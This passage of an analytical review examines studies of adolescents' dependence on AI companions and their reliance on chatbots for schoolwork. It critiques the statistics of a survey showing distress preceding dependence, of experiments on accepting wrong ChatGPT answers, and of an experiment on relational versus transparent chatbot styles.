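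The low figure for loneliness is also misleading because it leaves out any effect loneliness has through the other two measures. If lonely people are quicker to see a companion as humanlike and get more comfort from it, and become dependent as a result, loneliness would have started the process, but its effect would be counted under the other two measures. Lonelier users did report that the conversations satisfied their needs more (a correlation of 0.34). The survey also can't show whether loneliness leads people to start using a companion, because everyone in it already used one.

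Liu and colleagues found some sign that need makes a difference. The link between satisfaction and dependence was stronger among lonelier users (about 0.41, compared with 0.23 among the less lonely). But the difference was smaller, and could easily be due to chance, when they looked only at users of the five named companion apps.

### Distress came before dependence

Few researchers have questioned the same teenagers more than once. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes follow-up evidence on adolescents as "especially limited". In the main study, *AI Technology panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues gave paper questionnaires to Chinese students in the spring and autumn of one year. They analysed the answers of the 3,843 students who took part both times, whose average age was 13.

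The researchers tested whether one thing in spring predicted another in autumn, after allowing for how high the second already was. An effect of 0.1 means that students who were one standard deviation higher on the first measure ended up a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the second. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from the average.)

| In spring | In autumn | Effect |
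|---|---|---|
| Depression | Dependence on AI | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | Dependence on AI | 0.078 |
| Dependence on AI | Depression | 0.018, could be chance |
| Dependence on AI | Anxiety | 0.018, could be chance |
| Using AI to escape problems | Dependence on AI | 0.115 |
| Using AI for social connection | Dependence on AI | 0.107 |
| Using AI for entertainment | Dependence on AI | −0.004, could be chance |
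| Using AI for information | Dependence on AI | −0.010, could be chance |

The last four rows come from models that also included depression. The results with anxiety were almost the same.

So depressed and anxious students became more dependent on AI, with no noticeable effect in the other direction. The effects are small. An effect of 0.104 is about 0.07 of a point on the dependence scale, which ran from 1 to 4. Small effects are usual in studies like this because most students who score high on a measure in spring still score high in autumn, which leaves little change to predict. The lack of an effect of dependence on depression or anxiety is fairly convincing, at least over half a year. Based on the published figures, the true effect of dependence on depression is unlikely to be above about 0.045, less than half the effect of depression on dependence.

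The motives are the closest this study comes to measuring beliefs. A student who turns to AI to avoid being alone presumably thinks of it as some sort of company. But the motives explain little of the link between depression and dependence. Depressed students became slightly more likely to use AI as an escape (0.072), and using it as an escape predicted dependence (0.115). Multiplying these gives 0.008, less than a tenth of the 0.104 link between depression and dependence. The result for social connection is 0.005. Beliefs about AI might explain some of the rest, but Huang and colleagues didn't ask about them.

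The study also covers much more than chatbots, since its questionnaire defined AI to include voice assistants such as Siri and service robots. The researchers date both rounds to 2022, but the definition they report giving the students mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only at the end of November that year. Either the dates or the definition must be partly wrong. Most of the students had probably never used a chatbot that could hold a long, affectionate conversation, so the researchers' conclusion that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary may not apply to teenagers who treat a Character.AI chatbot as a girlfriend.

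The researchers report that 17% of students were dependent in spring and 24% in autumn, but they counted anyone whose average score was above 2. If 2 meant "disagree", as it usually does on such scales, a student who disagreed with four of the five statements and agreed with one would count as dependent.

Newer follow-up studies are of adults or university students, and their results are less consistent. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more for company, but using chatbots more for company did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. This matches the Chinese result. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, people who used chatbots more later felt more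 isolated. The broad measure is more stable, but the single question may pick up short-lived feelings that the broad measure misses.

*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, which surveyed students three times, unexpectedly found that those who depended more on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which in turn went with less anxiety. The researchers don't conclude that dependence protects people. They point out that their scale covered things like needing reassurance from AI and worrying about being replaced by it, and may have identified students who were busy working with AI rather than students with a harmful habit. A high score for "dependence" evidently means different things in different studies, so their results aren't repeated tests of one question.

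### Social compensation

The Chinese results fit an explanation called social compensation. On this view, lonely or anxious teenagers turn to chatbots for company or comfort they lack elsewhere, and become dependent because the chatbot meets that need. They may also come to believe that it cares about them, as the theory of Epley and colleagues would predict. The belief and the dependence would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

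An invented example shows how strong this false impression could be. A school has 100 lonely students and 300 others. Among the lonely students, 50% believe that a chatbot cares about them and 40% are dependent on one. Among the others, 10% believe this and 10% are dependent. Within each group, believers are no more likely to be dependent than non-believers. But across the whole school, 23 of the 80 believers are dependent (29%), compared with 47 of the 320 non-believers (15%). A survey that didn't ask about loneliness would find that believers were about twice as likely to be dependent.

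The reasons young people give support the idea that need comes first. The Jed Foundation, an American youth suicide prevention charity, and the company Surgo Health surveyed over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. The Jed Foundation reports that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and that 65% said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. If the 65% refers to those users, it comes from only about 160 people. Those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health.

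Two further studies link personal use of chatbots with other problems in young people's lives. Researchers surveyed 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12. According to the university's summary, *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, the 21% who had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships were more likely to have serious emotional problems, to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. A predictable, calm chatbot might well appeal to a child whose parents are volatile. But the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure loneliness or why the adolescents used AI, so they didn't directly test whether the adolescents were using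 it to compensate for such problems. Kim and colleagues found that more anxious teenagers prefer a warm chatbot, which is also what we would expect if emotional need comes before dependence.

The largest recent American study, by the Jed Foundation (2026), surveyed more than 5,500 middle- and high-school students between October 2025 and April 2026 about different kinds of AI use. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, close to a third had asked it for advice on relationships or other problems, and more than a tenth talked to it for companionship. Students who used it in any of these ways, or for emotional support, tended to be lonelier and in poorer mental health, and more of them had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. More than half of the students used AI for schoolwork, and the foundation's summary reports no such link for that use.

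Research on older students also finds that the link between chatbot use and mental health differs by type of use. The review of generative AI and adolescent mental health describes one study in which depressed Chinese college students were more likely to use AI for companionship but no more likely to use it for learning. In another, young adults who used it for learning and exploration were less depressed, anxious and lonely, while those who used it for emotional support were more depressed and anxious. Given these differences, it makes little sense to ask whether chatbot use in general goes with poor mental health.

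All the American schools behind these figures belonged to the foundation's programmes, and some may have joined because their students were struggling. The July preview put the share who used any type of AI at four in five, but NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), from 30 October, reported that 90% of the same group had used a chatbot. Chatbot users can't outnumber AI users, so the two figures must come from different ways of counting.

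Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data don't show whether the AI use or the distress came first. For suicidal thoughts, the distress could plausibly have come first, because a student's history of them may predate their first use of a chatbot. Anne Maheux, the psychologist whose team studied what young Americans type into AI apps, told NPR that preliminary data suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. That would not contradict social compensation, which explains why teenagers turn to a chatbot but not whether it helps them.

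### How to tell need from belief

So far there is better evidence that emotional need leads teenagers to depend on chatbots than that their beliefs about chatbots do. Distress came before dependence in the one follow-up study of adolescents, and some of the Reddit posters lost interest in their chatbot characters once they had company. But no study seems to have measured teenagers' beliefs about a chatbot and then followed them to see who became dependent, so the effect of those beliefs has not yet been properly tested.

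Both explanations may be partly right. Loneliness may lead a teenager to believe that a chatbot cares about her, and the belief may then keep her coming back. In that case, correcting the belief would help even though loneliness was the original cause. The table shows the results each possibility would produce in three kinds of study.

| What researchers could do | If belief alone drives dependence | If need causes both separately | If need leads to the belief, which leads to dependence |
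|---|---|---|---|
| Follow equally lonely teenagers, only some of whom believe that the chatbot cares | Believers become more dependent | No difference | Believers become more dependent |
| Persuade some lonely teenagers, chosen at random, that it doesn't care | Their dependence falls | No change | Their dependence falls |
| Give some lonely teenagers, chosen at random, more human company, and never mention chatbots | No change | Their dependence falls | Their dependence falls, because the belief fades |

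The first study would be the easiest, but the teenagers would have to be equally lonely throughout, not only at the start, and the measure of dependence would have to exclude feeling understood. The second would test the belief more directly, but only if the teenagers changed their minds. Researchers would have to challenge the belief that the chatbot cares, perhaps by showing that the same character professes love to thousands of people, because telling teenagers that it is a machine would not be enough. They would then have to ask the teenagers again what they believed.

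Trials of this kind could run for weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. With lonely teenagers, researchers would also have to find out whom they talked to instead of the chatbot. A girl who stopped believing in her chatbot and then confided in nobody would score as less dependent, but she could be worse off.

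## Schoolwork: what students believe about accuracy and learning, and what they do

Researchers can compare beliefs with reliance more easily in schoolwork than in emotional life, because they can mark a homework answer right or wrong. A student who thinks chatbots make mistakes has a reason to check their answers, while one who thinks they weaken her thinking has a reason to do some of the work alone, even if the chatbot's answers are always right. Recent surveys have asked mostly about the effect on thinking, while experiments have tested whether students can spot a bad answer.

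### Who hands over the thinking

NORC surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), published that August. The margin of error was 4.3 points. Of these teenagers, 70% used AI for schoolwork, and they could select more than one of the following uses.

| Use of AI for schoolwork | Share of those who use it |
|---|---|
| Get an answer, then fix or improve it "based on what I know" | 35% |
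| Get an answer and rewrite it to sound like them | 31% |
| Get an answer and use it as it is | 25% |
| **At least one of these three** | **63%** |
| Get ideas or work out how to start | 45% |
| Check an answer they have finished | 43% |
| Get feedback on an answer they wrote first | 40% |
| **At least one of these three** | **77%** |

In its press release, Common Sense Media described the 63% as using AI in ways that "offload critical thinking". That definition is broad enough to include students who correct the chatbot's answer from their own knowledge. Common Sense Media argues that even they skip the work of arriving at an answer. But the question didn't cover whether they had tried the problem first, and 65% of all the teenagers said that when they get stuck they usually start by trying again themselves or asking someone. Without the students who only correct answers, the figure would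 be between 31% and 56%. Asking a chatbot for ideas also hands over some thinking, but it is counted as help without direct answers.

At least 40% of users must have chosen something from both halves of the table, so the halves don't describe two separate groups of students. The survey also didn't measure how often students did each thing, so a student who copied a single answer counts the same as one who copies homework every night.

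The 70% includes teenagers who used tools such as Grammarly. In Pew's survey by McClain and colleagues, which asked only about chatbots, 44% of teenagers used them for some or a little of their schoolwork and 10% for all or most of it, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). That total of 54% is roughly in line with Common Sense Media's survey, where 68% of the AI users, or about 48% of all teenagers, had used a general tool like ChatGPT.

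In a Common Sense Media survey, 39% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments, and 38% said they came up with fewer ideas of their own. More of them (66%) said AI helped them understand the work and not just finish it faster. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said students understand the threat to learning but find AI "too tempting and convenient" to resist. The survey supports this for only a minority of them.

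Common Sense Media did not publish a comparison of these answers with the ways students used AI, so we can't tell whether students who were aware of the risk offloaded less. Based on the totals alone, between 3% and 62% of students who get answers from AI could feel they are missing out. The students who offload most might even be the most aware, since those who use AI only to check finished work have little to feel guilty about.

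### Harm to students, or harm to me

*More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) comes closer to comparing belief with use. In a December 2025 RAND survey of more than 1,200 students, from middle school to college, 67% agreed that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% in February. *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, a summary by the California School Boards Association, reports that 60% of AI users agreed, compared with 78% of non-users.

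Since 62% of the students used AI for homework, more than half of those who thought it was harmful must have used it (about 56%), compared with about 75% of the other students. Some students may avoid AI because they think it is harmful, while others may think well of it because they already use it and don't want to believe they are harming themselves.

Students' worry about AI and their use of it for homework both grew during 2025. The share of middle-school students who worried that AI would hurt their critical thinking rose from 48% to 68% between February and December, and the share using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% between May and December (Prothero, 2026, *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*). Use might have grown faster without the worry. Students who were not worried and whose schools allowed AI used it most, so permission may matter as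 well as belief.

Whether a student uses AI at all is also a crude measure of reliance. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that RAND distinguishes AI that does a student's thinking from AI that helps a student think harder. A worried student could keep using a chatbot but start asking it only to criticise her drafts. The published comparison of users and non-users would miss that change.

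Gallup, the American polling company, asked more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29 similar questions in early 2026. *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports that 42% thought AI would hurt their critical thinking, compared with 49% a year earlier, so Gallup did not find the rise in concern that RAND did. Gallup also asked about learning in the future, and K-12 Dive, an education news site, gives the result for school students alone.

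| Survey | What the question was about | Who answered | Share who saw harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Missing out on learning oneself | AI users, 13–17 | 39% |
| Gallup | Critical thinking in "your lives" | Everyone, 14–29 | 42% |
| RAND | Critical thinking among students | Middle school to college | 67% |
| Gallup | Whether AI built mainly for speed will make learning harder | School students | 74% |

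Students seem more willing to say that AI harms learning in general than that it harms their own. The surveys differ in other ways too, and Prothero describes the RAND result as worry about one's own thinking, while Schwartz refers to "students' critical-thinking skills". But if the pattern is real, it helps explain why so many students use AI even though they call it harmful. A student may think that AI makes other people lazy but that they use it properly themselves. Gallup's question about speed makes this especially easy, because a student can agree with it and still think that their own chatbot explains things.

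### Weak answers in French classrooms

Surveys can't show whether students notice when an answer is poor. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15 six science problems and an hour with an early version of ChatGPT. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, the message a user types to a chatbot. Some prompts were precise, and others were so vague that they tended to produce general answers. The students judged each suggested prompt, used it or wrote their own, rated each answer, and finally explained the science in their own words.

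The researchers sorted ChatGPT's answers into good explanations and weak ones, which were vague, isolated or circular. Students rated 75.9% of the good answers and 71.4% of the weak ones as useful. By the researchers' measure, students were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

The 71.4% doesn't measure how often students accepted wrong answers, because a weak answer could be entirely true. The researchers also counted the middle of their three ratings as "useful", although it described an answer as general or incomplete, so a student who gave that rating to a vague answer had judged it correctly. Students gave middle or top ratings to good answers about as often as to weak ones, which still suggests poor judgment, but comparing only the top ratings would be a fairer test.

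The clearest gap between belief and behaviour came before ChatGPT answered, when students chose a prompt. When they judged a suggested prompt to be bad, they still used it 75.9% of the time. This was more reasonable than it sounds, because the prompts students wrote themselves led to good explanations only 38.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the vague suggested ones. Students could easily have asked follow-up questions to get better explanations, but they asked only 22 in 378 attempts at a problem. On average, they explained about half of the problems correctly.

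Students with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at judging both prompts and answers. Students who felt more confident in their knowledge of the subject were also worse at judging answers, although the researchers did not test that knowledge. Students who reported managing their own thinking better were somewhat better at judging prompts.

These links may not be reliable. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a later study of 116 students by the same researchers, self-ratings did not predict anything about chatbot use. Two thirds of those students had attended a workshop on chatbots, which may have weakened a link that exists among students without that training. But with only 63 students in the earlier study, testing many correlations can easily produce a few by chance.

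### Right and wrong answers in Estonia

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) directly measured how often students accepted wrong answers. In October 2024, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school, aged 18 or 19, tried eight maths puzzles meant for students about five years younger. With each puzzle they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. They either took its answer or chose from four others.

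The students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers and 71.5% of the right ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But 34 of the 36 accepted at least one wrong answer. Students who took longer over a wrong answer were less likely to accept it, which Puppart and Aru read as a sign that fast thinking causes overreliance. However, students who took longer over a right answer were also less likely to accept it, so taking longer seems to have been associated with rejecting answers, whether they were right or wrong.

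Chatbots now solve much harder problems than these, so a student today would run into fewer errors of this kind, but she wouldn't necessarily be better at noticing them.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of university students taking quizzes with ChatGPT, seems to show the opposite. Students ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong in 46 of about 315 attempts, and followed ChatGPT to a wrong answer in only 14. The researchers conclude that the students did not over-rely on it, but whether that is right depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong. If it gave only 20 wrong answers, following 14 of them would be a worse record than the Estonians'.

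### Why a correct belief may change nothing

A student who knows only that chatbots make mistakes can't tell which answers are wrong, as in the earlier example of 20 homework answers. The student can check everything, which takes as long as doing the work, or check nothing. A warning about where errors occur would be more useful. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment with adults, by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text explained that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data. People who read the text relied less on the system when it was wrong.

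A student who rightly doubts an answer may still not know enough to correct it. When the Estonians rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong answers, they chose the correct one only 22 times out of 69 (32%), while guessing among the four remaining options would give 25%. In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), a study of a high-school physics lab, one group knew enough physics to work out that ChatGPT's equation for the speed of sound had the right form but gave a constant in the wrong units. In most other exchanges, the groups seemed to take ChatGPT's answers as true. One group said it could be trusted because it knew about earlier research.

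But a lack of knowledge can't explain every failure to check. In one of the wrong solutions in Estonia, an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted the solution's conclusion. Spotting that error doesn't take advanced maths. These students may have looked at the answer without reading the working, or may have found the puzzle so tiresome that they didn't care whether the answer was right.

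Schools can also make it sensible for students to ignore a correct belief. Suppose a chatbot would get a student 80% on a worksheet in five minutes, and working alone would get her 70% in an hour. She may be sure that she would learn more in the hour. But if the worksheet counts towards her grade and the test is two months away, copying gets her a higher mark now for less work. In Common Sense Media's survey, 51% of users said AI made them a more successful student, and fewer felt they were missing out on learning. The pressure to copy grows if everyone else seems to be doing it. According to MeriTalk SLG, a news site on government technology, 41% of the school students in Gallup's survey thought most or all of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they weren't supposed to.

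Rules alone may not remove the incentive to use AI for schoolwork. Of the teenagers who used it for schoolwork, 44% had found that their school blocked a tool, and 59% of that group switched to a personal device.

Grades can't be the whole explanation either. Nobody graded the Estonian puzzles, yet students accepted half of the wrong answers. They may have been careless because the puzzles weren't graded, so we can't infer from this how they would treat homework that counted. None of these researchers varied the reward. A teacher could test its effect by telling some randomly chosen classes that homework would count toward their grade, and the others that only a test taken without chatbots would count. If students in the second group copied less while believing the same things about AI, grades would be part of the reason students copy.

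### Reading about chatbots and practising with them

Teaching could help with some of this by telling students where errors tend to occur and what to do about them. Few American teenagers seem to have been taught much about this. In the August survey, only 26% said a teacher had ever discussed in class how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

Puppart and Aru tested a short lesson, a text that took about four minutes to read. Before the puzzles, they randomly assigned 19 of their students to read it. The text covered how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of its errors. The other 17 students read only a general introduction.

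| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right answers rejected | 37% | 19% |

The difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the text might have cut acceptance by as much as 27 points or raised it by as much as 13. The rise in rejected right answers is less likely to be due to chance. Students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, so they had apparently learned something, but it made them more suspicious without making them more accurate. On average, they accepted 0.3 fewer wrong answers than the others and rejected 0.7 more right ones. Because students rarely found the correct answer after rejecting a wrong one, those who read the text probably solved about 0.6 fewer of the eight puzzles as a result.

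The study's design exaggerates the harm of rejecting right answers. The researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options once a student had rejected it, so anyone who rejected a right answer could only choose a wrong one. At home, a student who doubts a right answer can work through the problem and come back to it. The American girls in an earlier workshop, who became disillusioned after seeing ChatGPT fail, might also have rejected correct answers if someone had then asked them to judge some.

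*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a French study, tested a two-hour workshop that combined explanation with practice. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer may be incomplete or wrong, and they discussed faulty answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 students who had not attended used a chatbot to work on science problems that were not part of the workshop practice.

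| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a vague suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a precise suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a vague one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The biggest change was in follow-up questions, which the students in the first French study had hardly ever asked. The workshop students' judgments of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was precise. Their caution didn't hurt them as it had hurt the Estonians. When students who hadn't taken the workshop replaced a precise prompt with their own, their answers were about 4 points out of 20 worse, but workshop students' answers were no worse.

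It is less certain that the workshop taught them to tell good prompts from bad. They rejected more of the vague ones, but the difference between the workshop's effects on vague and precise prompts could be due to chance. They may instead have become more willing to change any prompt and better at writing a replacement.

The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual students at random, so a class with a stronger science teacher might have asked more questions even without the workshop. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the science session, and if they were the less keen ones, their absence made the results look better. Two days is too short to show whether a habit lasts.

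This is still the best evidence here that teaching can change what teenagers do with a chatbot's answer. But asking the same chatbot another question is a limited check, because the chatbot can repeat its mistake. The researchers deliberately left out checking facts against other sources, so their trial doesn't show whether students would do that. It also can't separate the effect of learning how chatbots work from the effect of practising with them. The Estonian result suggests that explanation alone is not enough, but four minutes of reading is hard to compare with two hours in a classroom. A fairer comparison would give some classes two hours of explanation and others two hours of practice, then test which students caught a wrong answer a month later.

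## The relational and transparent chatbot experiment

A lesson about chatbots only helps if students remember it when they are using one. A chatbot can also describe itself during the conversation. To test how children react to this, Kim and colleagues showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 two written conversations, one with a chatbot that talks like a devoted friend and one with a chatbot that mentions having no feelings. Most children preferred the chatbot that talks like a friend. The researchers' published numbers don't support their other conclusion, that children found the two about equally helpful. If children did find them equally helpful, a company could make its chatbot more open about what it is without making it seem less useful.

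The researchers preregistered the experiment (filed their plan in advance) in July 2025 and released the paper that December. They recruited parents through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Each parent completed a survey and passed a second link to one child, so the researchers couldn't see who filled in the child's answers.

Of these 11- to 15-year-olds, 58% had used a companion app such as Character.AI or Replika, but few children in the Internet Matters survey in Britain had used either app. The families in the experiment may have been unusually keen on AI, or some parents may have answered for their children.

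### Two conversations about a group project

In both conversations, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, then decides to say something the next day. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 write the text in April 2025. They asked it to make one chatbot a best friend with whom "you're never alone", and the other a caring assistant that makes clear it has no real emotions.

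| | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 175 words, 5 replies | 179 words, 6 replies |
| A typical line | "I've got your back no matter what happens" | "Many students feel similarly in these situations" |
| How the chatbot refers to itself | "I" | "AI" and "it" |
| What it conveys about its feelings | It cares and is proud of the student | AI doesn't experience feelings |
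| Advice | Telling the group how you feel could help | Calmly explain how being overlooked affected you; the group may not have meant it |
| How the student begins | "Today was awful" | "Today wasn't good" |

The children read the two conversations in random order and rated each chatbot on five-point scales. Then they chose which one they would want to chat with in real life. Parents read the same conversations and chose one for their child.

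### What children and parents chose

The published percentages leave out everyone who wanted neither chatbot or wasn't sure. The last two columns put them back in.

| Choice | Children, as published (253) | Parents, as published (264) | All 284 children | All 284 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% | 60% | 50% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% | 12% | 27% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% | 17% | 17% |
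| Neither | – | – | 10% | 6% |
| Not sure | – | – | 1% | 1% |

The relational chatbot was the clear favourite among children, but 27 children wanted neither chatbot, nearly as many as the 35 who chose the transparent one. Kim and colleagues write that more than half of parents preferred the relational style, but the share was just under half when all parents were counted.

Parents chose the transparent chatbot about twice as often as children did, and often explained that children need reminding that AI has no real feelings. Parents who chose the relational one tended to have lonely or socially anxious children in mind. Some of the difference between parents and children may come from the wording of the answer sheets. The children chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", while the parents' version also described one as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the other as the honest "helper"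 chatbot. Calling one chatbot honest suggests that the other isn't, which may have discouraged parents from choosing the relational one.

The researchers also compared the children as a group with the parents as a group, but did not report how often a parent and child from the same family disagreed about which chatbot to use.

Some children disliked the relational chatbot's warmth. In the Children and Screens podcast interview *The Costs of Youth Attachment to AI Companions*, Kim says that children who preferred the transparent chatbot described the relational one as "too creepy" or as trying too hard. Several also wrote that they liked the transparent chatbot's honesty about its emotions.

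### Was the transparent chatbot as helpful?

The children's average ratings, from 1 to 5, were higher for the relational chatbot on every scale.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap | Published probability of such a result by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 2.5% |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | Under 0.1% |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 1.5% |
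| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | Under 0.1% |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

Kim and colleagues don't count the gap in helpfulness as a real difference because its p-value, 0.082, is above the usual threshold of 0.05. But this gap is larger than the gap in trust, which they accept as real, and the children's ratings varied by about the same amount on both scales, so the helpfulness result is worth checking.

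A simpler test, which is not in the paper, needs only the published averages and standard deviations. Each child rated both chatbots, so we can take each child's helpfulness rating for the relational chatbot, subtract the rating for the transparent one, and ask whether the average difference of 0.41 could be due to chance. That depends on how much the difference varied between children. The standard deviations of the two ratings were 1.04 and 1.14, so the standard deviation of the difference can't be more than their sum, 2.18. It would be that large only if the children who rated one chatbot highest always rated the other lowest. Even in that extreme case:

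t = 0.41 ÷ (2.18 ÷ √284) ≈ 3.2

The gap in helpfulness is very unlikely to be due to chance. A t above about 2 counts as statistically significant, and chance alone would produce a t of at least 3.2 well under 1% of the time. The true t is almost certainly higher, because children who rated one chatbot as helpful tended to rate the other as helpful too. The paper's supplement gives a correlation of 0.35 between the two ratings, which makes t about 5.5.

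The researchers probably missed it because of how they adjusted for other traits, such as age, sex and parents' education. If a model allows the gap between the chatbots to grow or shrink steadily with age, and ages are entered as 11, 12 and so on, its main test of style measures the gap for a child aged zero. The study included no such children, so the estimate is extremely uncertain and a real gap can look like chance. Schneider, Avivi-Reich and Mozuraitis (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of the Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA)*, explain that researchers can avoid this by subtracting the average age from each child's age, so that the test measures the gap for a child of average age.

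Kim and colleagues don't mention doing this or say which traits they kept in the helpfulness model, so the explanation is an inference. But their other results fit it. They report an F statistic, which equals t squared when two chatbots are compared, so values above about 4 are significant. For emotional closeness, F was 94 in the main analysis but only 9 in a model that included how often children used ChatGPT. Including ChatGPT use should have made little difference, because the researchers found no sign that the gap in closeness depended on it.

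The supplement reports seven extra models of helpfulness, each adjusting for one trait. The gap in helpfulness was significant in four of them, with F between 16 and 32. It wasn't significant in the model that adjusted for ChatGPT use, or in two models that compared very unequal groups. One of these compared the 15 autistic children with everyone else, and the other compared the 16 children who had never used a chatbot with everyone else. The pattern of F values suggests that these two models gave both groups equal weight, so that 15 children counted for as much as the other 269. The main text reports that the results for human-likeness, likability and closeness held up in the extra models, but doesn't mention that the gap in helpfulness was significant in most of them.

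The same problem probably makes the paper understate its main finding. Style accounts for about 2% of the relevant variation in human-likeness ratings in the main analysis, but 27% in the model that takes account of the use of companion apps, which about half the children had tried.

Even a sound test with a result of 8.2% wouldn't have shown that the chatbots were equally helpful, only that the study couldn't rule it out. To show that two things are about equal, researchers have to test for that. *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* reports some evidence of this kind for a conversational chatbot and a menu-based one. More students said they would go to the conversational one for help, but the difference was small enough that the two may be about equally acceptable.

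In the podcast, Kim cites the helpfulness result when she argues that chatbots for children should be transparent by default, unless there is a strong reason for the social cues. But the transparent chatbot scored about 0.4 of a point lower on helpfulness (probably between 0.26 and 0.56). If the ratings are right, a child may find a transparent chatbot less helpful and switch to a warmer one from another company.

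Transparency may still be worth a 0.4-point drop in perceived helpfulness. The children still rated the transparent chatbot 3.88 out of 5. Their ratings also reflected only how helpful it seemed, and its advice was arguably better, because it suggested how to raise the subject and offered an innocent explanation for what the group had done. Kim says her colleagues in clinical psychology don't think a good therapist agrees with everything a patient says. But if transparency makes a chatbot seem less helpful, the argument for it has to be that emotional closeness harms children, and this experiment didn't examine harm.

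### One sentence about feelings

The experiment shows that the wording of a chatbot's replies changes how children see it. The same children rated both chatbots, in random order, so the gaps in their ratings can't be due to differences between groups of children. The experiment can't show which part of the wording made the difference.

The transparent chatbot mentions its lack of feelings only once, in its first reply: "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". GPT-4.5's draft had a second such statement, which isn't in the version the children read. In the remaining sentence, the chatbot denies having feelings but says it "knows" what upsets people, so a child could believe the whole sentence and still think that the chatbot understands her.

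The two chatbots also differ in almost every other way. The relational one says "I", offers to talk, praises the student and promises to stand by them. The transparent one refers to what many students feel and to what research shows. The students differ too, since one had an "awful" day and thanks the chatbot, while the other's day "wasn't good". The transparent chatbot might have received the same ratings without the half-sentence about feelings.

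Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tone and self-description are hard to separate here, and suggest that future studies vary smaller elements. That shouldn't be difficult, because a chatbot can be warm and open about what it is at the same time. It could say, "I'm an AI, so I don't have feelings, but that sounds like a horrible day and your ideas deserved a hearing." With four versions, researchers could tell the effects apart:

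| | No statement about feelings | States that it has no feelings |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | Close to the relational chatbot | Not tested |
| **Neutral** | Not tested | Close to the transparent chatbot |

Kim and colleagues' results don't show how much of its appeal to children a warm chatbot would lose by admitting that it has no feelings. If the loss were small, companies could add the admission and keep the warmth, but a large loss would suggest that children mind the admission itself.

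Reading both conversations may also have exaggerated the gaps. A polite assistant can seem colder when compared with a chatbot that promises to be there whatever happens. The researchers could check this by comparing only the ratings children gave to the first conversation they read, but they don't report that comparison.

The ratings are also weak evidence of what the children believed. The human-likeness score averages five scales, including fake to realistic, machine-like to human-like, and communicates poorly to communicates clearly, so a high score may reflect only how the chatbot writes. Nobody asked the children whether either chatbot had feelings or cared about the student. The transparent chatbot still averaged 3.30 on the closest measure, slightly towards the human end, so its one statement about feelings did not lead most children to see it as plainly machine-like.

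### Which children preferred the warm chatbot

The researchers also compared the children who chose the relational chatbot, the transparent one or both. They used standard questionnaires on which the average for American children is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. (Social isolation has its own scale, from 8 to 40.)

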